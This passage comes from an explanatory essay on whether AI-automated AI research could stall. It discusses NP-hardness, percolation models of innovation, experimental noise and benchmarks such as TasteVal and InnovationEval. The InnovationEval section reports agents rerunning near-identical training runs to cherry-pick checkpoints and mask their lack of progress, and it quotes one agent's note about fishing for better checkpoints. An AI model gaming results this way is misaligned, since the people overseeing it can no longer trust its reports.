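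Another possible explanation is that industrial formulas divide into communities. In 2012 Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy linked variables that appear in the same clause and looked for communities, which are dense groups with few links between them. Most industrial formulas had clear communities, while random formulas had much weaker ones. Two years later, Zack Newsham and colleagues found that this structure was correlated with solvers' running times. But in 2016 Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed that randomly generated formulas with strong communities can still take these solvers exponential time, so communities alone can't explain why industrial formulas are easy.

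In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi reviewed candidate measures of structure and found none that both predicts running times well and comes with a theorem guaranteeing that solvers will be fast when it is small. Backdoors and treewidth support good theorems but explain solvers' performance poorly, and community structure has the opposite problem. Structure clearly makes many large problems tractable, but theorists can't reliably tell in advance which ones, so the quickest way to find out is usually to run the solver.

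### Fifty design choices

Structure could matter in AI research too, although no theorem extends these results to it. Suppose engineers are considering 50 changes to a training recipe. If each change helps or harms regardless of the others, they can test them all in 50 experiments. If some changes help only in combination, testing every combination of a given size takes many more.

| Changes that must be made together | Combinations to test |
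|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 230,300 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 |

Each interacting change added to a pair or larger group multiplies the work by between 9 and 16, so a company with ten times as many chips could handle about one more.

Far fewer experiments are needed if the changes have the right structure. If they form ten groups of five, and changes interact only within a group, testing all 32 settings of each group takes 320 experiments and covers interactions among up to five changes. Or suppose five major choices affect everything else, and the other 45 don't interact with one another once those five are fixed. Testing each of the 45 under all 32 settings of the major choices takes 1,440 experiments, provided the engineers know which five are the major ones.

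Even without such structure, fewer experiments are necessary than the table suggests, because one experiment can test many combinations. If a coin toss sets each of the 50 switches in every run, any particular three are all on in one run out of eight on average. After 75 runs, the expected number of groups of three that have never been on together is below one. Reaching the same point for groups of five takes 459 runs. A computer can then compare all 2,118,760 groups of five with the results in very little time, so most of the search is done by computation, which takes far fewer resources than experiments.

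In practice the engineers would need more runs than that, because they have to distinguish the effect of one triple from the effects of the other changes and from random variation. A model with 25 untested changes may also fail to train, and the engineers would learn little from a failed run about which combination was good.

### Do design choices interact?

Some improvements to AI training interact very strongly. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Their image-recognition network had needed 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy. Batch normalisation alone cut the steps needed to match that accuracy to 13.3 million. Adding a fivefold increase in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and a few smaller changes cut them to 2.1 million. Without batch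 normalisation, the same increase made the weights grow until the computer could no longer represent them, so an engineer who tested the higher learning rate alone would have rejected it.

The benefits of different changes can also overlap. In 2017 Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind combined six improvements to an agent that learned to play Atari games, then removed each one in turn. Removing some of them hurt performance badly. Double Q-learning, a correction for overestimated scores, had helped the original agent when added alone, but removing it from the combined agent made little difference to median performance. Hessel and colleagues suspect that another of the six improvements already kept the estimates down. With this kind of overlap, ten changes that each have a compute multiplier of 1.2 would have a combined multiplier of less than 6.

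Other evidence suggests that large interactions are uncommon. In 2014 Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown found that a few settings accounted for most of the variation in the performance of machine-learning programs and satisfiability solvers, even those with very many settings. In 2017 Elad Hazan, Adam Klivans and Yang Yuan built a tuning method on a similar assumption. Their program tries random settings of dozens of switches, identifies the few switches and small combinations of switches that best explain the results, fixes those and repeats. On an image-recognition network, it found better settings than standard tuning methods did and was at least ten times as fast.

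If most useful combinations are this small, the exponential growth in the table will do little to limit automated research, and an agent that adds one change at a time will find many of these combinations. But this evidence comes from the settings of working programs, and designers tend to keep settings as independent as they can because that makes software easier to use. A new architecture may need several unfamiliar parts before it works at all, and a study that varies the settings of an existing one can't measure how often that happens.

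## Can research go around the problems it cannot solve?

A company facing an intractable problem can settle for a different goal, describe the problem another way, or handle only the cases that come up in practice. Premise 3 of the argument is that some problems in AI research allow none of these. The best evidence against this premise is that AI researchers have already got around several problems that theorists had proved NP-hard.

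### Training three nodes

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training can be intractable even for a tiny network. Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden nodes. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A third node combines the two hidden nodes' outputs into an answer, plus or minus. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right answer on every training example.

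The proof turns a seating puzzle into training data. Some people have to sit in two rooms, and certain groups of them must not all end up in the same room. This is easy if every group is a pair, but NP-hard once groups can have three members. Blum and Rivest give each person one input and write three kinds of example:

- nobody present: plus
- one person alone: minus
- a whole group together: plus

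A few extra examples force the network to output plus only when both hidden nodes are on. Each person's own example must therefore switch off at least one node, which determines the person's room. If the examples for everyone in a group switched off the same node, the group's example would switch it off too, because the weights add up, and the network would get that example wrong. Weights that fit all the examples can therefore be converted into a valid seating plan, and vice versa.

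Training a neural network can remain hard even when a rough fit is enough or the data is simple. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Stephen Judd that training is NP-complete for some networks even if they only have to get two thirds of the examples right. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a two-layer network is NP-hard even when each example consists of just two numbers.

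Companies train networks with billions of weights anyway, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly. This works because the companies changed the problem in several ways.

People who train neural networks got around the hardness theorems by changing the goal. The theorems concern fitting the training examples, while a company wants good predictions on new data. A perfect fit can make those predictions worse if the network memorises chance features of the training set, which is known as overfitting. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), none of the complexity papers on training deal with overfitting.

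Changing the representation can also help, as an example from Blum and Rivest shows. One variant of their network outputs plus when exactly one of its two hidden nodes is on, and training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single node can learn anything this variant can, in polynomial time, if its inputs also include the product of every pair of original inputs. Exactly one hidden node is on when one node's total is above its threshold and the other's is below, so subtracting each threshold from its total and multiplying the results gives a negative number. Expanding that product leaves only terms with one or two inputs, which a single node can add up. With 100 inputs there are about 5,000 pairwise products. The larger representation is easier to train, but it can also fit patterns that the original network couldn't, so it may need more examples to learn the right one.

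Real training data, such as photographs and text, also differ from the instances in hardness proofs, which are built to encode problems like seating puzzles. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) cites a result by Chen, Klivans and Meka that learning certain networks is fixed-parameter tractable if the data follow a bell curve and the network's output doesn't change too abruptly. Theorems like this show that the hardness depends on which data we allow, but they don't explain why gradient descent works as well as it does, because real text doesn't follow a bell curve.

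### Sums that nobody calculates

Probabilistic inference is another case. In the 1980s, AI researchers built networks of causes and effects, such as diseases and symptoms, to work out how likely each disease was for a given patient. With 100 diseases, each present or absent, an exact answer can require adding up the probabilities of about 10³⁰ combinations. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993.

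Researchers used approximations anyway. One method draws random combinations of diseases, in proportion to how well they fit the symptoms, and counts how many include the disease in question. With 10,000 independent draws, the typical error is at most half a percentage point, however many diseases there are. It is hard to get draws that reflect the symptoms, and the method fails to do so on the worst networks, but it was good enough on many of the networks people wanted to use.

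Language models avoid a huge sum by changing how they represent the probability of a text. A model could score every possible text and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing each by the total. For texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that total has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. A language model instead calculates the probability of each token given the ones before it and multiplies these probabilities together, which takes 100 sums of 50,000 terms each, or five million terms. Some questions remain hard, such as how likely a text is to end in "yes" regardless of what comes before, and people estimate the answers by generating many texts and counting.

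So NP-hardness alone is poor evidence that a problem will block research. But these examples are a biased sample, since today's AI consists of the methods that worked, and we hear less about the problems that nobody got around. Human researchers also found the substitutes in these examples, and agents like Prime Intellect's, which were poor at coming up with new ideas, might not have found them.

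### A grid of possible technologies

In 2005, the economists Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen proposed a model that gives a precise way to ask how often research can go around a problem it cannot solve. It uses percolation theory, which physicists developed to describe things like liquid seeping through porous rock. Each cell of a grid stands for a possible technology and is feasible with probability q, independently of the others. Researchers start at the bottom and can advance only through feasible cells connected to what they already have, so they have to go around infeasible ones.

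A grid of three rows and three columns is small enough to count by hand. Say that researchers can step only between cells that share a side, and want to get from the bottom row to the top. With three feasible cells, they succeed only if the three form a straight column, which is true of 3 of the 84 possible arrangements. With six feasible cells, the three blocked ones stop them only by forming an unbroken chain from the left edge to the right, with diagonal links allowed, like the path of a king in chess. There are 17 such chains, so 67 of the 84 arrangements have a route. With seven or more feasible cells there is always one. Combining these counts, with formulas from Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, gives the chance of a route:

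| Probability that a cell is feasible (q) | Chance of a route on the 3 × 3 grid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 77% |

The chance rises gradually on this grid and more steeply on larger ones. On a very large grid it jumps from almost zero to almost one at q ≈ 0.593, a phase transition like the one in random 3-SAT. Below that value, the feasible cells form isolated patches, and progress ends at the edge of one. Above it, there is almost certainly a way across, although the path may be long and winding if q is only just above the threshold.

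In the full model, researchers search at random from the best-practice frontier, the best technologies in use so far. Kun, Kocsis and Farkas (2008), in *Cellular automata for the spreading of technologies in socio-economic systems*, report that the model reproduced a pattern seen in real innovations, which come in clusters whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with most clusters small and a few enormous. If that is right, a field can go through lulls and bursts of discovery without its researchers reaching problems they can't solve or getting better at research.

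### When does more skill help?

The model can easily be adapted to AI research, though it was not built for it. Suppose a cell is open only if its technology is physically possible and an AI is skilled enough to develop it. If these two conditions are independent, q is the share of technologies that are possible multiplied by the share that an AI is skilled enough to develop. Long routes exist only if this product exceeds 0.593.

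| Share of technologies that are possible | Share of these the AI must be able to develop |
|---|---|
| 55% | no level of skill is enough |
| 65% | 91% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 95% | 62% |

In the second row, an AI that improves from 88% to 93% raises q from 0.572 to about 0.605, and a grid of isolated patches becomes one with routes across it. An improvement from 70% to 75% leaves q below 0.49, so the AI explores somewhat bigger patches but still gets stuck. In the last row, going from 88% to 93% only shortens some detours, because the grid already had plenty of routes. Somebody watching from inside a patch couldn't easily tell whether a five-point improvement would open routes across the grid or change very little.

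This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one blocked row contains only 1% of the cells, but no path can cross it even if every other cell is open. Uneven tractability could produce such a row. If AI fails at every problem of a certain kind, and every line of research eventually needs one of those problems solved, then AI can't get around them, however often it succeeds at other problems. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that AI research contains such a row, and even many scattered failures wouldn't make that claim true.

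The threshold also depends heavily on which cells count as connected. It falls to about 0.096 when each cell connects to the 44 nearest cells instead of only 4, according to *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020). Researchers who can combine ideas several steps apart would then cross a grid with nine in ten cells closed. They could also step over the single blocked row.

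Real research can also shorten the route to a distant technology. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) describes how this happens when a combination of parts becomes a single new part, so the next inventor needs one step where the last one needed several. A software library does this for AI engineers. In US patent data, *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) found that about 40% of inventions reuse an existing combination of technologies, far more than a random search would produce. Reusing what has worked saves effort, but it could also keep inventors away from less familiar routes.

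Nobody has mapped how the problems in AI research connect, so nobody knows whether the map contains walls or what q is. The success rate of OpenAI's model on open mathematical problems is probably a poor estimate of q, because the list consisted of problems people had failed to solve, which are unlikely to be typical. We can use the map model to see what we would have to measure, but not to predict whether the research loop will stall.

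### A claimed proof that AI can't learn to be human-like

One group of researchers argues that there is a wall, and that it stands in front of human-level AI itself. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. They make the job as easy as they can. Dr Ingenia has perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them, can use any learning method, present or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and Dr Ingenia only has to find it some of the time. ("Slightly" here means by at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the length of the description of a situation.)

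Their proof that even this is intractable relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some program up to a given size predicts every label correctly or no such program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. One could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on 1,000 new ones. If the program gets 600 right, a good program must exist, since guessing would get about 500 and almost never more than 550. If repeated attempts all score about 500, there is no good program. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no such method exists.

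van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be nothing like a human mind, and that systems which seem human-like have not faced rigorous enough tests. They also reject the obvious way around, which is to model language, perception and other abilities separately and then put them together. If both steps were tractable, they argue, the whole task would be too, and that contradicts the theorem.

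In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof needs a learner that works on any data a fast program could generate, but Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. A learner could predict people very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction disappears. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and the scenes people respond to are made of objects and parts.

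Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still goes through if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. If sound, the proof would therefore rule out learning to label those photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. The same steps would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a certain average. The reasoning is like calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether the formula is an instance of 2-SAT, which is easy.

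One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody can learn to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that people do such things with pen and paper. If the data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out the key, prediction is impossible, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learning method finds most easily. Image-recognition networks learn photographs well partly because their design suits photographs, and some design might suit human behaviour equally well.

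This reply seems right, and it means that very little about real AI systems follows from the theorem. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, the reply doesn't prove that learning human-like intelligence is tractable. But the research loop doesn't need human-like behaviour. An AI that designs better training methods could differ from a human researcher in almost every respect and still be useful, so here too there is an easier goal.

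### Which problems have no obvious substitute?

Judgements that are hard to check are more likely to block research. When engineers gave up on finding the best weights for a neural network, they could still test the trained network on data it had not seen and confirm that it served their purpose. Replacing a problem with an easier one is much harder without such a test.

Long-run generalisation may be one problem that research cannot go around. A company wants to know how a model will perform on tasks that its developers haven't tried, perhaps over months of use, and whether a training method that helps now will also help later models, but it has to judge from the tests available today. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees a persistent gap between test results and performance in use. His *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that agents can lower a model's loss on a test set, but that people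 don't always find a model with a better score more useful. Companies can forecast how loss falls as they add compute, but the value of the lower loss is much less predictable. Lambert also thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after the main training run, lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things.

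However, human researchers can't measure long-run generalisation either, and AI has improved very quickly with imperfect tests standing in for it. A company can also release a model and learn from how people use it. To test the research loop, it can give the new model some research to do and see whether the results are better, which is much closer to the real goal than loss on a test set. Lambert doubts that getting better at some tasks will make models better at building their successors. That is a reasonable worry about benchmarks with a single score, but a company can check it by experiment, which gives research a way around the problem. The experiments may still be too small or too short to show the full value of an idea like the transformer.

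No theorem makes generalisation hopeless, either. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats the others on every possible problem. This rules out a guarantee for arbitrary future tasks, but the actual future tasks aren't arbitrary. Whether tests on today's tasks predict performance on tomorrow's is an empirical question, and so far they have predicted it moderately well.

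Choosing research directions may be a stronger candidate. Lambert expects models to level off at research because there are too many things to try and no single number to improve. He thinks the best researchers stand out by getting many ideas to work together, and that agents that excel at improving one metric haven't shown they can do this. Prime Intellect's agents relied on new human records, which fits his view. But Lambert wrote this in March, and models have improved a lot since then.

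Attempting many problems can sometimes make up for not knowing which to choose. When OpenAI's model attempted a long list of open problems in mathematics, nobody had to know beforehand which ones it could solve. A human mathematician who can work on only a few problems a year needs good taste in choosing them, but a system that can attempt thousands cheaply needs much less. The same approach works in AI research for ideas that a small experiment can test. But when a fair test requires a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a company can run only a handful, and somebody still has to decide which ones.

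## When do experiments set the pace of discovery?

Even a company that chose its training runs perfectly would have to wait for the results. Losses vary by chance from run to run, each run takes time, and some improvements become apparent only in large models. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still face these obstacles, though it could often reduce them.

### Telling a small gain from luck

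Suppose an agent has found a training recipe that lowers a model's loss by 0.005 on average. The loss varies between runs of the same recipe because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Say its standard deviation is 0.01. If the agent trains one model with the old recipe and one with the new, then keeps the recipe that gave the lower loss, it will keep the worse recipe 36% of the time.

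Averaging over repeated runs reduces the role of chance. With n runs of each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 0.01 × √(2/n). Researchers usually want a useless change to look like a real difference no more than 5% of the time, so they ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of noticing a change that does help, which requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that cut-off. The gain of 0.005 therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

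n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.01 / 0.005)² ≈ 63.

Confirming this small gain takes 63 runs per recipe, or 126 in all. Confirming a gain half as large would take about 250 runs per recipe, while confirming a gain of 0.01 would take only 16.

These runs don't depend on one another, so a company with enough chips can do them all at once. By the tenfold test for premise 4, noise is therefore mostly a compute problem. But with ten times as many runs, researchers can detect differences only about 3.2 times smaller. If they find the large gains first, confirming the smaller ones that remain will take more and more compute.

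How much this matters depends on the size of a run. A run in the CIFAR-10 speedrun lasts about two seconds, so repeating it takes very little time. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports 200 reruns of a solution by Fable, or about six minutes of training. OpenRSI, a research community that turns real model-development projects into tests for agents, lists a sample pre-training task at 18,432 H100-hours per run. Repeating that run 200 times would take 10,000 H100s about 15 days.

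### Choosing better tests

A good experimenter can often get the same answer from fewer runs. One method is to train a model with each recipe from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, so that some of the random variation affects both results and cancels out in the comparison. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed falls by nine tenths, to about 7 per recipe (in practice a few more, because the researcher has to estimate the spread from a small sample). This fails if the new recipe changes training so much that the paired results are no longer correlated.

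Testing many changes in each run, as with the 50 design choices, also saves runs. Comparing 20 changes with a shared baseline, one at a time, takes 21 × 63 = 1,323 runs. If each run instead uses a different half of the changes, about 126 runs can test all 20, provided the changes don't interact. But testing more changes produces more false alarms. If all 20 are useless, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will seem to help.

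The biggest saving may come from not running poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the skill this requires separately from coding. The model under test plans the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100. The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning existing models, and each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

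Opus 5.5 achieved a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to reach the same score. Its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably chooses better experiments than the experts on these tasks, but how much better is very uncertain. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

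Models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach has improved at the same pace throughout. Measured against the experts' final scores, regardless of the compute used, their performance has doubled every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, which probably favours the models. An agent that picks excellent experiments for a single chip may do less well when each test takes weeks.

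### Rediscovering SDPO

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a training method, not just run experiments efficiently. Owen and Bye (2026) report its early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes.

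Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that stayed within the task's scope achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also used noise to hide their lack of progress. They repeated almost identical training runs and picked out good results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). In the example with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten runs of an unchanged recipe would beat the average by about 0.015, three times the real gain that takes 126 runs to confirm. Using extra compute this way makes a result look better but less informative.

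The models failed at execution and at learning from experiments, as well as at coming up with ideas. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra reproduced part of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The method works, so the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from its tests. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

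More chips would probably not have solved this, because the agents used part of their budget on runs that could not have produced useful information. The agents were limited by their skill, and that limit may be temporary. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago, and the two models that were tested fairly now have successors.

InnovationEval also covers just one innovation, and a different one might have suited the agents better or worse. *MLS-Bench* has a broader design, with 140 tasks in 12 domains. In each task, an agent must improve one part of a machine-learning system and show that the gain holds in other settings and at other scales. It can also be hard to say why an agent failed. R&D World describes a small study in which people judged agents' research papers on questions they had spent months working on themselves. Its coauthors couldn't agree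 on whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or "epistemic lock-in", where an agent sticks to an early idea.

### Rounds that have to wait

Some delays remain even if every experiment is a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish between a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning from results, and a bigger cluster, which allows more experiments in each round. A bigger cluster can't always replace a longer run, because researchers often need one result before they know what to test next.

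Suppose a project has five rounds of experiments that last two weeks each. If people also need two weeks after each round to analyse the results and write the next experiment, the project takes 20 weeks. Even an AI that did their part instantly would need ten weeks, because the experiments themselves take that long.

Extra chips can shorten each experiment only up to a point. The company can also use them to start follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. Suppose each round has three possible outcomes, each calling for a different follow-up. Running two rounds at once then takes 1 + 3 = 4 experiments, three rounds take 13, and all five take 121. With ten times as many chips, the company could run two rounds at once but not three, so the project would still last six weeks.

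Better judgement helps here too. A researcher who can predict most outcomes needs to run only the likeliest follow-up in advance, and one who sees early that a run is failing can stop it. A researcher might also find a smaller or shorter experiment that answers the same question.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Smaller experiments save chips and time, but they can give the wrong answer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most of the improvements each raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than 10. Adding published estimates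 for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, still gave a total below 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. One is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gain from the switch, extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, is a factor of 352. The other change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7.

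Multiplying by 2.6 for the remaining improvements gives a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

A small difference in how fast two designs improve with compute is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an old and a new design do equally well in a small test. When the old design is given 1,000 times the compute, the new one needs only 1,000^0.8, or about 250, times as much to reach the same loss. The new design then has a compute multiplier of about 4. At a million times the compute, the same formula gives a multiplier of about 16. A researcher who compared the two only in the small test would see no reason to switch.

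A better researcher would compare the designs at several small sizes and extend the trend. This can work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was already growing at small sizes, though their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, tiny by current standards. But they knew beforehand which design had won, and extrapolation magnifies errors. If the difference between the designs' exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the multiplier of 16 would become 8 or 32.

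Companies have followed a faulty extrapolation of this kind. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Later studies traced the error partly to the first study's small models and partly to choices in its analysis, such as leaving out some of each model's weights. A more careful researcher could have corrected the analysis without any larger runs.

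It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current AI research. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small models, ran no experiments on data, and covered no innovations after 2023. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, although they cite an argument that this estimate is itself about ten times too high. Small models also seem to have gained a lot. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match it, but better data might.

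If large gains do depend on scale, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle both to recognise the best ideas and to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, whereas under the usual formula, A × T, capability would rise a hundredfold. In the extreme case, AI researchers could invent better algorithms for years without any benefit until more chips arrived.

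Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because companies kept adding compute, with the amount used for notable models growing about fourfold each year. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for ideas that work at that scale. This can't be tested against the historical record, because compute was growing the whole time.

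### Where do AI researchers see the bottleneck?

Interviews with people who do this work give different answers, mainly because the interviewers asked different questions. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D*. They considered planning and forming hypotheses vital but fairly quick, and spent much of their time coding and debugging. One estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. Only three mentioned compute as a practical obstacle to automation.

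One of the eight also raised a problem that InnovationEval later illustrated. If an agent tries a method and reports that it failed, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and checking may take as much time as the agent saved.

In March 2024, Leibowich and colleagues interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025). They asked each researcher to imagine a company where labour was no longer scarce because it had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute kept growing at the usual rate. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but their estimates of how quickly AI would advance varied widely.

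| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Even the most optimistic estimate is far below 900, so all five researchers expected extra thinking to replace compute only partly. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast as usual. The pace would then have to drop to roughly twice the usual to fit the ten-year estimate in the table.

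Much of the disagreement was about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Estimates of the speed-up from eliminating all bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, and estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher argued that people already choose experiments well and that noise limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better would help a lot. TasteVal's results support the second view, at least for small tasks, since a model has now beaten the best of several experts.

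Others worried about methods that work only at large scale. One gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a researcher testing it on those smaller models could have abandoned one of the most useful techniques of the past decade.

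In the most recent and largest of the three studies, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because generating many ideas was easy. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

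None of these samples is representative. Leibowich and colleagues found all five of their interviewees through their own professional networks, and Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. How often interviewees mentioned a constraint doesn't show how important it is compared with the others, and some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve. All the interviews predate current agents.

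Still, the answers are consistent. Coding takes most of people's time when they write the code themselves, but they wait for experiments once code takes little time to produce. Agents now write much of the code at AI companies, so the scenario Leibowich and colleagues described is closer to current practice than the working days Owen recorded in 2024.

### Waiting for cells instead of chips

In laboratory sciences, much of the waiting is for experiments rather than computation. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can rapidly test changes to AI systems, while progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback. Cells need time to grow, and a trial that measures whether a drug improves five-year survival can't finish until five years after the last patient joins.

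Noise affects the required sample size in the same way in drug trials and training experiments. If a drug's effect is half the size of the typical variation between patients, a trial with the same statistical standards also needs about 63 patients in each group. A hospital can treat these patients in parallel, just as a company can run training experiments in parallel, but the hospital has to recruit people rather than buy chips.

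A more efficient algorithm or a faster chip can shorten a training run, but neither can shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. AI could choose better candidate drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and it could analyse the results in minutes, but a successful trial would still need the full five years of follow-up.

Drug developers, like AI researchers, use proxies. They may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Such a proxy can be as misleading as a small model. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

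One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that AI applications such as robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors need data from the physical world, which would arrive far more slowly than AI could analyse it. The best use of AI might then be to design laboratories that produce results faster. For these fields, the equivalent of buying more chips is building more equipment, which helps only with experiments that can run in parallel.

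AI research mostly avoids this kind of delay because nearly all its experiments run on computers. New chips are an exception because they depend on manufacturing and construction that take years, which is why Chan and colleagues expect software to provide the faster feedback. Measuring long-run generalisation directly is also slow, because it requires observing months of real use.

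## How far can the slowest tasks hold back the rest?

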